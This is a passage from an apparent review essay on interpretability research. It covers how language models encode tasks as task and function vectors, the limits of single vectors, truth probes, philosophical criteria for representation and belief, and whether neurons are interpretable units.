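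Han and colleagues measured task decodability in pretrained models. This is the share of prompts whose task matches the most common one among their ten nearest neighbours in activation space. In Llama-3.1-8B, tasks with higher decodability generally had higher accuracy. Patching in the average activation raised accuracy by up to about 14% on these tasks, and by about 2% on tasks whose activations overlapped. In OLMo-7B, decodability and accuracy gradually rose together during pretraining.

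They then fine-tuned either the first or the last ten layers of Llama-3.1-8B. In a separate test, they changed the prompt without any training. The tasks were to find a word with a certain part of speech and to apply a logical operation to binary numbers.

| Change | Word task: decodability | Word task: accuracy (%) | Binary task: decodability | Binary task: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 25.5 | 0.43 | 26.2 |
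| First ten layers | 0.95 | 69.4 | 0.85 | 90.2 |
| Last ten layers | 0.68 | 33.9 | 0.43 | 66.3 |
| Prompt | 0.97 | 34.4 | 0.90 | 57.2 |

Training the first ten layers worked best, as expected under this account. But training the last ten also raised accuracy on the binary task by 40 points, even though it could not affect decodability, which was measured at an earlier layer. The changed prompt made the word tasks almost perfectly decodable, yet accuracy reached only 34.4%, so a model can identify a task without being able to perform it. Changes to early layers also affect every later layer, so the gain from training them may not come only from better task inference.

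Decodability is also uninformative when tasks don't need separate treatment. Han and colleagues trained another transformer on several kinds of regression. It performed most of them well, but its activations for the different kinds overlapped, apparently because the same method worked for all of them.

### Recognising old tasks and learning new ones

A model might infer a task by recognising one it saw in training or by working out a new one. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found a separate circuit for each method in two-layer transformers. They trained the models on sequences from K Markov chains, each of which sets the probability of the next state given the current one.

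One circuit is an induction head that finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what followed them. It works even for chains that the model has never seen. The other recognises chains from training. Its first layer turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector λ, and its second attention layer averages these vectors:

φ = (1/n) Σ λ(previous state, current state), summed over n pairs

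The final MLP uses φ and the current state to predict the next state. The average φ is a task vector, because patching it in from another chain makes the model predict according to the other chain.

With fewer than about 94 chains, the models memorised them without forming the induction head. With more, the induction head formed first. The recognition circuit replaced it after enough training, but only if there were fewer than an estimated 7,000 chains. The second attention layer then switched from matching states to averaging over the whole sequence, much as some Pythia heads change from copying to building function vectors. The task vector in these models selects from memorised chains, but Gibson and colleagues show that a similar circuit can in principle handle new chains, though only in some architectures.

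How long an induction head takes to form depends on the setting. In a simplified model, Gibson and colleagues derive a time that grows roughly as N/log N, where N is the sequence length. In a different one, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) derive a time that grows with the square of the context length (*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*).

The division into early inference and late application also doesn't describe how inference might proceed over several layers. Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, treat the function vector as a running summary that each layer uses to select what to read from the demonstrations next. This is useful when the possible tasks form a tree. Once a model has identified the right branch, it can ignore the others, whereas a one-layer model has to select everything it will read in advance.

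Raj and Reddy gave shallow and deep models the same total capacity for reading from the demonstrations. Deeper models did no better when the hidden weights followed a Gaussian distribution, because what a model has read so far then doesn't affect what is best to read next. For tasks arranged in a tree, deeper models made smaller errors, but they still did worse than the best strategy that Raj and Reddy calculated. Forcing a deep model to read what it would have read for another task did the most damage when the change began in an early layer and the two tasks were on distant branches. Language models may not organise natural tasks in a tree. If they do, early layers should contain partial task vectors that distinguish broad kinds of task, such as translation and arithmetic, and later layers should narrow these to a particular task.

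## What a single task vector cannot carry

A task vector compresses a set of demonstrations into one activation, so it may lose information that the task requires. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* derives one such limit from a simplified transformer and then looks for it in real models.

### One blended demonstration

The paper's linear combination conjecture is that an inserted task vector works like a single demonstration formed from a weighted sum of the original ones. Wang and colleagues found that demonstrations contribute to a function vector roughly additively, which supports the weighted-sum part of the conjecture.

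The theory uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, the step that turns attention scores into positive shares adding up to 1. Let the columns of the matrix X be the demonstrated inputs x₁ to xₙ and those of Y the outputs y₁ to yₙ. Apart from a constant factor, the best one-layer model of this kind predicts

ŷ = y₁(x₁·x) + … + yₙ(xₙ·x) = YXᵀx

for a query x. It adds up the demonstrated outputs, weighting each by how similar its input is to the query. The matrix YXᵀ is the model's estimate of the task.

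When the prompts also contain an arrow between each input and output, training can lead the first layer to write a blend of the demonstrations at every arrow. If β lists the weights, the blend has the input Xβ and the output Yβ. Copying it into a prompt with no demonstrations gives the model exactly one, so its estimate of the task becomes

Yβ(Xβ)ᵀ

This matrix has rank one, so all its outputs lie on a single line. For any query x, the prediction is Yβ multiplied by the number (Xβ)·x.

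Suppose the task is to swap e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1), and the prompt demonstrates both directions. With separate demonstrations, the prediction for e₁ is e₂(e₁·e₁) + e₁(e₂·e₁) = e₂, which is correct. Blending the two demonstrations equally gives the input (1, 1) and the output (1, 1), so the prediction for both e₁ and e₂ is (1, 1), a tie between the two answers. Giving the first demonstration twice the weight of the second makes the input (2, 1) and the output (1, 2). The prediction is then (2, 4) for e₁ and (1, 2) for e₂, so the model answers e₂ both times.

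The paper proves that a rank-one matrix can map x to y and y back to x only if y = x or y = −x. Both x and y are outputs of the matrix, so they lie on the same line, and applying the matrix twice must restore the original length.

### Tasks that run both ways

To test this prediction, the researchers combined familiar tasks with their inverses. In one of these bijection tasks, the model has to capitalise lowercase letters and put capitals into lowercase, as in "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →". Each cell of the table gives Llama-7B's accuracy first with ten demonstrations and then with a task vector.

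| Task | Forward | Reverse | Both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase to uppercase | 1.00 → 0.91 | 1.00 → 0.99 | 1.00 → 0.55 |
| English to French | 0.83 → 0.84 | 0.82 → 0.70 | 0.54 → 0.35 |
| English to Italian | 0.84 → 0.78 | 0.82 → 0.74 | 0.70 → 0.47 |
| Present tense to "-ing" form | 0.99 → 0.95 | 1.00 → 0.97 | 0.80 → 0.41 |
| Present to past tense | 0.98 → 0.91 | 0.99 → 0.96 | 0.52 → 0.33 |
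| Singular to plural | 0.88 → 0.78 | 0.94 → 0.89 | 0.76 → 0.51 |
| Copy a letter | – | – | 1.00 → 0.98 |
| Antonym | – | – | 0.83 → 0.73 |

Ordinary prompting was also less accurate on most two-way tasks, so the fairest comparison is the share of prompting's accuracy that the vector preserved. That share was at least 84% in 15 of the 16 one-way tests in the full results, but only 51% to 67% on the eight two-way tasks other than copying and antonyms. On the letter task, the model usually gave the right letter but guessed whether it should be upper or lower case.

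If one vector acts as one demonstration, several vectors should help. The researchers tested this in Llama-13B by replacing the activation at every arrow of a short prompt with a different task vector. With four ordinary demonstrations in the prompt, accuracy on the bijection tasks was 67.2% without vectors, 70.4% with one vector at the last arrow and 72.5% with vectors at all five arrows. Depending on the number of demonstrations, the extra vectors added 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points in Llama-13B and less than 1 point in Pythia-12B. These gains are consistent but about the size of the variation between runs. The paper attributes this to real models relying most on the last arrow, because only that position can draw on the whole prompt, whereas the linear model weights all arrows equally.

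### How far the theorem reaches

Taken literally, the theorem rules out some tasks that models can do with a task vector. If every prediction is a multiple of one vector, the highest-scoring word can only be one of two, depending on the sign of the multiple. Such a map could not capitalise or copy 26 different letters, yet Llama-7B capitalises them with 91% accuracy using a task vector. The theorem's exception for copying (y = x) applies to only one vector at a time, because a rank-one matrix that copies one letter does not copy the others.

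The model must therefore get most of the mapping from elsewhere, most likely from what its later layers have already learned. Han and colleagues found that models learn to apply different tasks as they learn to distinguish them. On this view, a task vector only has to select an operation that the model has learned, and doesn't have to contain a table of capital letters.

This suggests another explanation for the bijection results. Translating into French and translating into English are separate operations, and a vector from mixed demonstrations may partly select both. Copying and finding antonyms are the same operation in both directions, so the vector only has to select one. With ordinary prompting, the model can also look back at the demonstrations that resemble the query. This explanation predicts the same failures without assuming that the model's map has rank one or that antonyms have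 opposite vectors. The assumption about antonyms is doubtful because words such as "hot" and "cold" occur in similar contexts.

There is some evidence that real models build the vector as the theory describes. Just before the layer where inserting a task vector worked best, the last arrow in the prompt drew on the outputs of all the demonstrations. Later demonstrations also affected the vector more than earlier ones, as the theory predicts when attention is limited to earlier tokens. But this evidence is about how a model forms the vector, and the rank-one limit depends on how the model uses it. When the researchers reproduced task vectors in linear transformers, a vector worked about as well as one demonstration, but they used only tasks whose own matrix had rank one. The published abstract states the conjecture more cautiously, with the vector encoding one demonstration "distilled from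 the original ones".

Task vectors can also be improved without changing the model. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, trained vectors directly and found them more accurate than extracted ones. The later layers transformed these vectors largely linearly, first rotating them towards directions that favour the relevant labels and then mostly changing their length. This makes a linear theory more plausible as an approximation, although a fixed contribution to the output could not by itself pick the right word for each query. Training a vector on the two-way tasks would show whether those tasks are beyond any single vector or only beyond vectors extracted in the usual way.

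New facts may be harder to transfer than familiar operations. One experiment in *Task Schema and Binding* (2025) used prompts that paired people's names with foods or sports. Patching the outputs of late MLPs from a food prompt into a sport prompt shifted the predictions towards foods in every trial. When the residual stream from a prompt that paired Tim with basketball was patched into one that paired him with tennis, the model answered "basketball" only 62% of the time, and success depended on the model's priors. The two tests patched different components, which may explain part of the gap.

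### Answers with several parts

Most experiments on task vectors use one-word or even one-token answers. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025) built a more varied test of 3,096 tasks from a collection of instructions. They extracted each vector from Llama-3-8B with seven demonstrations, and another language model graded the resulting answers from 0 to 10. Layer 15 worked best, but its average correctness score was still below 3. Scores for using the right format were higher.

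The vectors did well on some tasks, such as choosing a topic for a headline or translating a sentence into French, but failed when the model had to label each part of its input. When asked to categorise "Banana, Pen, Shark", the model labelled each word if it was given demonstrations, but repeated the three words in different orders if it was given the vector instead.

Tikhonov and colleagues suspected that such tasks need several vectors. They had a language model turn descriptions of cars into structured records with the colour, city and car model. As it wrote each record, they replaced its activation at each step with one from the last demonstration. At six important points, the average probability of the correct token ranged from 0.42 to 0.93. With a single vector at the start, the average was at most 0.55 and almost the same as with no vector.

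Three of the six tokens were the attribute names, which are the same in every record. An activation taken just before the word "color" may already encode that word, so it could supply the answer instead of the subtask. The three values are better evidence, because an activation taken from a demonstration about a green car can't supply "red". It must have carried the subtask of finding the colour.

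### Finding what "not" applies to

A task can also be hard for a vector because the answer depends on the structure of the input. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) tested this on sentences from reviews. One task was to find the negation word, and the other was to find its scope, the part of the sentence that it negates. In "I do not call customer service often", the scope is "call customer service often". The test sentences combined words in ways that didn't occur in the demonstrations.

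One study tested function vectors and task vectors in GPT-J and Qwen3-4B, counting only sentences the model had solved with ten demonstrations. Accuracy at finding the negation word reached about 90% in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B. For scope, it ranged from 0% to 50%, depending on the model, vector type and answer format. Task vectors generally did better than function vectors here. They replace the whole activation, so they can also overwrite unhelpful information from earlier layers.

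The success with negation words is not very impressive, because every sentence contained "not", "no" or "n't", and a vector that made the model copy one of these would often succeed. With ten demonstrations, the models found the right word in only 62% and 64% of all sentences, about the same as the 65% from a simple baseline. The poor results on scope are also hard to interpret. Vectors did poorly when the model had to copy the whole phrase, which requires several correct tokens in a row, and also when it had to give only the last word. Even with demonstrations, the models got only 25% and 33% of last words right, so they may never have inferred the task well enough to form a good vector.

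### Task operators

One proposed remedy is to replace the vector with an operation that also depends on the query. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, start from an equation that holds for every attention head:

u = w u′ + b

Here u is the head's output when the prompt contains demonstrations, and u′ is what the output would be if the head did not attend to them. The number w is the share of attention on tokens outside the demonstrations, and b is the demonstrations' attention-weighted contribution to u.

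Suppose a head would output (0, 2) without the demonstrations. With them in the prompt, it gives them 75% of its attention and reads an average of (4, 0) from them. Then w is 0.25 and b is (3, 0), so the output is (0, 0.5) + (3, 0) = (3, 0.5). Adding b alone would give (3, 2), because the original output would not be scaled down by w.

The equation is exact for each prompt, but w and b vary with the query. Xiong and colleagues average them over 32 unlabelled queries and apply the averages at every layer, to both the new prompt and the tokens the model generates. The table gives accuracies in per cent for Qwen3-8B.

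| Task | No demonstrations | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator | Eight demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.0 | 49.2 | 36.7 | 67.2 | 68.8 |
| Uppercase | 0.0 | 94.5 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Reverse | 0.0 | 9.4 | 21.1 | 60.2 | 67.2 |
| Remove duplicates | 0.0 | 9.4 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 76.6 |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 58.8 | 73.7 | 63.6 | 78.6 | 90.8 |
| Harder maths (MATH500) | 19.0 | 26.0 | 22.4 | 50.6 | 61.2 |

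The operator came closest to ordinary prompting on all six tasks. Where demonstrations barely helped, as with harder maths in Llama models, the operator didn't help either, so it seems to reproduce their effect rather than just improve the model generally. Its lead over function vectors on removing duplicates is less certain than the others, because the averages over ten random sets of demonstrations were 63.9% and 55.8%, with standard deviations of 8.7 and 5.8 points.

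Much of the operator's advantage comes from being applied at more positions. In Qwen3-4B, it reversed 39.1% of sequences correctly when applied everywhere, but only 7.8% when restricted to the fixed wording around the query. Reversing a sequence depends on the individual items, so an intervention that doesn't act on them can do little. Translation was just as accurate with the restriction.

Xiong and colleagues also tried using only w or only b at the fixed wording. Accuracy dropped to 0% on all the word and sequence tasks, and they conclude that scaling and addition have to work together. This result doesn't show that addition alone can't convey a task, since function vectors are only added and reached 94.5% on the uppercase task in the same model. Errors may build up in the version with only b because it adds a vector at many layers at once.

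### A correction for each query

The matrix that Kwon and colleagues fitted to match the output of ordinary prompting also makes the vector depend on the query. Minimising the difference between the two output distributions directly would require iterative training, so they minimise the squared distance between the final activations instead. This has an exact solution, and they prove that a small distance guarantees similar outputs.

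The matrix isn't limited to rank one. Fitting it to 64 queries allows a rank of up to 64, and fitting it to 256 allows a rank of up to 256. In Llama-3.1-8B, its average accuracy on eight classification datasets was 72.2% with 64 queries and 75.2% with 256. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rank, since more queries also make the estimate more reliable.

The matrix helped much less when the model had to infer a numerical function from examples. On linear functions, its mean squared error was 5.13, compared with 5.23 for a function vector and 3.97 for ordinary prompting. A correction at the last layer may come too late for the model to compute a new function, even if the correction has high rank. With 30 or 50 demonstrations, fine-tuning a small set of extra weights throughout the model to match the same activations was more accurate on the classification datasets, but took about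 three times as long.

### Tasks as points in a subspace

The limits so far concern what one vector can make a model do. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, ask how many dimensions a model needs to distinguish related tasks. In their theory, each task is a list of d weights w, and all tasks in a family have the form

w = Uβ

where U is a fixed matrix with r columns and r is much smaller than d. A model that has learned U only needs to infer the r numbers in β. The main part of its error then depends on r and not on d, as long as the relevant and irrelevant parts of the input are nearly uncorrelated. A task is still a single vector here, but one confined to a small subspace. Each output in this theory is one number, so the rank-one problem doesn't arise.

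Tang and colleagues looked for such a subspace in Llama-3-8B, using 34 relations such as the one between a country and its capital. They compared the activations at layer 30 with the training targets and kept the directions that accounted for 98% of the covariance between them. This left 68 to 73 of the 4,096 dimensions. They then ran the same query after normal and after corrupted demonstrations, for example with shuffled answers, and changed the corrupted activation h to

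h + P(h* − h)

where h* is the activation from the normal prompt and P keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the subspace.

| Activation patched into the corrupted run | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 40.0 |
| Whole activation | 65.5 |
| 73-dimensional subspace | 60.5 |
| The other 4,023 dimensions | 40.0 |

Accuracy with normal demonstrations was 66.0%, so the subspace restored 20.5 of the 26 points lost, or 79%. Patching from a prompt for another relation made the model follow that relation 58.8% of the time. A random subspace of the same size, or one from an unrelated task, did so only 2% to 3% of the time.

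These controls show that the subspace contains information that affects the output, but that information may be the answer rather than the task. Layer 30 is close to the end of a 32-layer model, and the patched activation comes from a run with the same query, so it may already encode the correct word. The number of dimensions also suggests this. If the training targets recorded only which of the 34 relations applied, the method could find at most 34 directions. It found about 70, so the targets must have distinguished more than the relations. A better test would patch the subspace between prompts with the same relation but different queries. Patching from a prompt about France into one about Japan would make the model wrongly answer "Paris" if the subspace carried the answer, but would help it answer "Tokyo" if the subspace carried the task.

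## When a vector counts as a representation

If patching a subspace changes a model's answer, the subspace may contain the task or only the answer. A similar doubt arises whenever researchers call a vector the model's representation of something. In machine learning, "representation" often means any intermediate activation. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) uses the word as philosophers of cognitive science do, for a state that helps explain how a system performs a task. The argument that a truth direction or a task vector is a representation in this stronger sense has three premises.

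1. A simple probe can read the property off the activation.
2. The probe still works when researchers control for features that correlate with the property.
3. The model uses the vector to produce its output.
4. Therefore, the model represents the property.

### What decoding shows

The first premise is almost too easy to satisfy. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that a model's word vectors contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does, under the mild assumption that the sentence can be reconstructed from the vectors. Processing a sentence can't add information about it, and if the sentence can be reconstructed, none has been lost. We therefore can't use a sufficiently powerful probe to learn anything about the vectors that we couldn't have learned from the text. For example, a classifier with enough geographical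 information could label "Paris is in Japan" as false from the letters alone.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) raised a related objection, that a probe may learn the task instead of finding the answer in the activations. They proposed checking whether the same probe can also learn arbitrary labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* replies that, in terms of information, learning the task and probing for it are the same, so researchers should use the best probe they can. That is reasonable for measuring information, but a restricted probe is more useful for finding representations, because it shows that the information is in a form that later layers could easily read.

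Truth probes hold up fairly well against this objection. In the larger LLaMA-2 models, linear probes trained on number comparisons transferred to Spanish translations, even though they can't have learned any Spanish from the comparisons. For tasks, successful decoding is weaker evidence of a representation, because the task is already visible in the prompt. A probe could identify French-to-English translation just by detecting French words.

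### Correlated features

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains why the second premise can never be fully established for truth. Researchers need statements whose labels nobody seriously disputes, so they can't use "humans have free will" or "Keynesian economics is broadly correct". Among the statements that remain, truth coincides with several other properties, such as being both true and easy to verify online, or being accepted by scientists.

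Researchers can still rule out particular alternatives. They can use negated statements to distinguish truth from close association, and common misconceptions to distinguish it from popular belief. Likelihood is harder to exclude, since a direction trained on likely text also changed the model's labels. No dataset of settled facts can distinguish truth from expert consensus, because researchers rely on that consensus to label the statements.

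For task vectors, the main features correlated with the task are the format, the language and the kind of answer. These are easier to control for, because researchers can demonstrate the same task in another language or format. When researchers did this, they found that function vectors also carry some information about these features.

### Dormant pathways

Even a perfectly controlled probe may detect information the model does not use, a problem Belinkov (2022) discusses in a review of probing. Researchers usually address this by intervening on the model, but Makelov and colleagues (2023) warned that patching along a single direction can change the output through a normally dormant pathway.

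In an invented example, the first coordinate of an activation is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but no later layer uses it. The second coordinate determines the model's answer, but is 0 for all ordinary text. The table shows what happens when we patch from a true statement, (1, 0), into a false one, (−1, 0).

| What we patch | Resulting activation | Coordinate that determines the answer |
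|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Component along (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |

The model does not use the direction (1, 1) to represent truth, even though a probe along it separates true from false and patching along it changes the answer. The probe works because one component of the direction carries information about truth, though the model's output doesn't depend on that component. Patching changes the answer through the other component, which never varies in normal use.

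The example suggests two safeguards. One is to patch the whole activation as well, since a single direction with a larger effect than the whole activation is suspicious. The other is to use the mean difference, here (2, 0), which has no dormant part because it contains only differences that occur between real activations. This makes Marks and Tegmark's results more convincing, since the mean difference had the largest effects in most of their tests. Adding it at several layers in a row could still push activations out of their normal range. Vectors trained to flip the output, such as those that define truth cones, are more likely to have a dormant part, because training rewards any pathway that flips the output.

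It is also relatively safe to count a task vector taken whole from a real prompt as a representation, because the model produced that activation itself. This is less safe for a function vector, because it is a sum of attention head outputs from different layers, inserted at a single layer. The best evidence that models use these heads comes from ordinary few-shot prompts, where removing the heads lowers accuracy.

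For truth, a recent test of this kind had a mostly negative result. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models judged 41% to 89% of that period's false beliefs to be true, up from 3% to 6% without the persona, and truth probes' scores shifted accordingly. But removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%. Even a probe at the answer position, whose scores correlated with the answer at 0.82 to 0.94, accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect.

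So the first premise can be true while the third is largely false. But removing a few directions can leave the same information readable along others, and Ghosh is less certain about the mechanism than about the effect. Playing a medieval scholar may also bypass a signal that the model uses when it answers as itself. Schouten and colleagues' experiment supports the opposite conclusion, since moving a premise along a truth direction changed how the model represented the statements that followed from it.

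### The possibility of error

Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

- Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: an activation can, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

The pattern consists of the activations for all the inputs in a task, so no single activation has to meet the criteria. Harding offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition.

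The third criterion has no counterpart in the usual argument, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) helps explain why it matters. Smoke carries information about fire, and probes can show that activations similarly carry information about the world. But on the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, a state can carry the information that there is a fire only if there is one. A representation differs from information in this sense because it can be wrong.

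In Harding's account, an activation misrepresents an input if it leads later layers to process the input as though it had a property it lacks. This definition helps distinguish a model's mistakes from a probe's. Suppose a probe scores "The capital of Australia is Sydney" as true. If the model also answers other questions as though Sydney were the capital, and moving the activation towards "false" corrects those answers, the mistake is probably the model's. If the model's other answers are right, the mistake is probably the probe's.

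Harding suggests two kinds of intervention. One removes the information to test whether the model uses it, and the other corrects the information to test for misrepresentation. Inference-time intervention resembles the second, but it doesn't target only the errors.

Task vectors can also misrepresent. Given "put → put, cut → cut, go →", a model might copy the last word and answer "go" when the user wanted the past tense. If inserting a past-tense vector changes the answer to "went", the copying vector explains the error. But the demonstrations fit both tasks, so something other than the demonstrations must make copying the wrong task. Harding draws on an account in which a system's functions come from a stabilising process such as learning or selection, and notes that it is unclear whether in-context learning counts as one. If only training counts, the right task is presumably the one that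 best predicts how similar texts continue, even if this user wanted something else.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects two parts of this framework. It drops the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own, so a test for representation doesn't need to include misrepresentation. It also argues that a general account shouldn't make representation relative to a task. This matters for truth directions because some of them affect how models label complete statements but have little effect on how they finish incomplete ones. Harding could say that such a direction represents truth for the first task but not the second, whereas a general account must specify whether use in some tasks is enough.

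### Standards for belief

Calling a truth direction the model's belief is a stronger claim than calling it a representation. Some critics say a language model can't have beliefs because it only predicts sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that what a system was trained to do doesn't settle how it works. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth about many things because doing so helps them reproduce. Similarly, a model might track truth because it helps predict text, and the toy models of Ravfogel and colleagues show one way that could happen. This reply answers only the objection that language models can't have beliefs in principle, and whether a particular model has them is still an empirical question.

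Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the decoded beliefs to be mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer, since true beliefs are supposed to help explain the model's success. Truth directions are quite accurate on simple facts. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, since bad training data could mislead even a good reasoner, but decided reasonableness is much harder to test.

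Coherence requires the beliefs to be consistent with one another, to extend to combinations such as "A and B", and to stay the same when only the wording changes. For example, "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same score. General truth directions handle negation much better than the early probes. But unrelated premises and random characters shift the scores of some probes, and typos degrade most probes. The failures of CCS showed that coherence alone can't identify belief.

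Uniformity requires one decoding method to work across subjects. A direction that reverses its sign between subjects fails this requirement, even if it always lies along the same line. Some directions partly meet the requirement, because they transfer between very different kinds of fact but work poorly on counting and harder arithmetic. The requirement is partly about how useful a representation is to researchers. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model with separate truth directions for geography and arithmetic could still track the truth about both, although it would have no single belief-like representation. They also expect the standard to become easier to meet as methods improve, because researchers might learn to predict where each kind of belief is stored.

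Use requires the model to rely on the representation as one relies on a belief. This is harder to test for belief than for grammar. If researchers change the representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should write "is" instead of "are". Making a belief false has no such fixed effect, because the effect depends on what else the model is doing, and honest and deceptive models both need to represent the truth. One of Herrmann and Levinstein's proposed tests asks the model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers push "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", the model should choose the newspaper. That would be better evidence of use than a switch from TRUE to FALSE, which an intervention might produce by acting directly on the answer word.

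The four requirements apply to a model at one moment. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable its beliefs must be over time. This matters for interpreting Lampinen and colleagues' role-play experiments, in which the scores for a topic reversed during a conversation. The model may have changed its beliefs about that topic, or the direction may have tracked only what the character it was playing would say.

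### A sentence about its own probe

Jansma (2026) argues in *Truth is not a direction* that no probe can capture truth exactly, however good the model. The argument adapts Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language can't contain a predicate that applies to all and only its own true sentences. Jansma considers the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." The probe labels this sentence false if it is true and true if it is false, so the probe is wrong in both cases.

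To test this, Jansma trained a small probe on 120 labelled sentences in the model Qwen3.5-4B. It classified 94% of 36 new sentences correctly and failed only on arithmetic, such as "five times seven is thirty-five". Its scores for Tarski-type sentences varied widely. The probe correctly classified "This sentence is written in English", so self-reference alone wasn't the problem.

The argument is valid, but the sentence is less paradoxical than it seems. A probe is a fixed calculation, so it gives the sentence some label, and that label settles whether the sentence is true. A contradiction arises only if we also assume that the probe is never wrong. A second probe could classify the sentence correctly, though it would fail on a similar sentence about itself. Adding a "neither" label doesn't help, because the probe would still mislabel "The probe does not label this sentence true."

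Degrees of truth help only partly. Suppose the probe gives scores between 0 and 1, and "This sentence is not true" has the score x. Its score should also be 1 − x, so x = 1/2 is consistent. But "This sentence has a truth score below 0.5" should get 1 if its score is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and no score satisfies that rule. Allowing only statements that depend continuously on the score would exclude this sentence, but it would also exclude ordinary claims about exact scores.

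The same argument applies to nonlinear classifiers, as Jansma points out, and to any person who has to answer "true" or "false" to "You will call this sentence false". It doesn't affect probes for simple facts, because a sentence like "Paris is in France" doesn't mention a probe. A representation of truth doesn't have to be perfect, and on Harding's account it must be capable of error. Jansma argues against the idea that better models will converge on a direction that works as an oracle for all truths, but agrees that truth probes can be useful. Errors on simple arithmetic, such as five times seven, are a more pressing limit for the probes that make them.

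### An axis and a selection

A truth direction assigns each statement a single number, and reversing the direction swaps true and false. A task vector selects one procedure among many. Reversing the vector for naming a country's capital has no obvious meaning, and needn't produce the task of naming the country for a given capital. The midpoint between the vectors for copying a word and putting it in the past tense isn't a third task, though it may suit a prompt that fits both.

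The two vectors also play different roles. A truth direction classifies a text, so we can ask whether it is accurate and coherent. A task vector is more like an instruction, which we can assess by whether it selects the procedure that the demonstrations illustrate and whether the model can carry that procedure out. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that a network may contain several kinds of representation in several formats, so one account doesn't need to fit both vectors.

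"Linear" also means different things in the two cases. For truth, it usually means that the property can be read from a weighted sum of activations, and sometimes also that adding a vector can change it. For tasks, it mostly describes how the vector is built, since demonstrations contribute approximately additively and some vectors can be combined by addition and subtraction. The effect of applying a function vector, however, seems to depend on nonlinear computation in later layers.

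Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread makes a related distinction between features that are one-dimensional and features that behave linearly in the mathematical sense, and treats linearity as the much deeper property. Truth could occupy two dimensions, as in the account with t_G and t_P, and still behave linearly, while a single direction could behave nonlinearly.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single direction that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly Hewitt added it. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered the model towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task. These results contradict the common assumptions that a longer vector means more of the same feature and that adding vectors combines their features.

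A threshold in a later layer can produce the first effect. Suppose that when we add a direction with strength α, two later outputs are

A = max(0, α) − 2 max(0, α − 1)

B = max(0, α − 1)

Doubling the strength α from 1 to 2 changes A from 1 to 0 and B from 0 to 1, so one behaviour replaces another even though the direction is the same.

One could object that Hewitt trained these vectors to behave strangely, and that the directions a model normally uses may not behave this way. Hewitt replies that averages of activations are odd objects too, and asks critics to define "natural" precisely. The dormant-pathway example suggests part of a definition: a natural vector changes only what already varies between ordinary texts, and by no more than usual. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear, and the experiments don't show that a mean difference at normal strength would fail. But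 they do show that steering at one strength can't establish what a direction means at other strengths or in combination with other vectors.

### Neurons or directions

Researchers began looking for directions partly because individual neurons, the hidden units of a network's MLPs, seemed to mix unrelated concepts. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts to store than neurons stores several concepts in the same neurons. Several studies in late 2026 challenged this view.

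In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimated that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% are not yet understood. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis and notes that the figures depend on how heavily weak activations are weighted and on what counts as one job. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to steam engines.

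*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) supported the claim with experiments on another Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations studied raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given short descriptions of the neurons, a second model could also predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, compared with random text. These results fit the earlier finding in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as the set sparse autoencoders learn.

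*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to prompts about a password-cracking tool and to prompts about the author of a Gospel, and in both cases it contributes "John" to the output. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases. Facts were still spread over many neurons, but most of those neurons represented related concepts.

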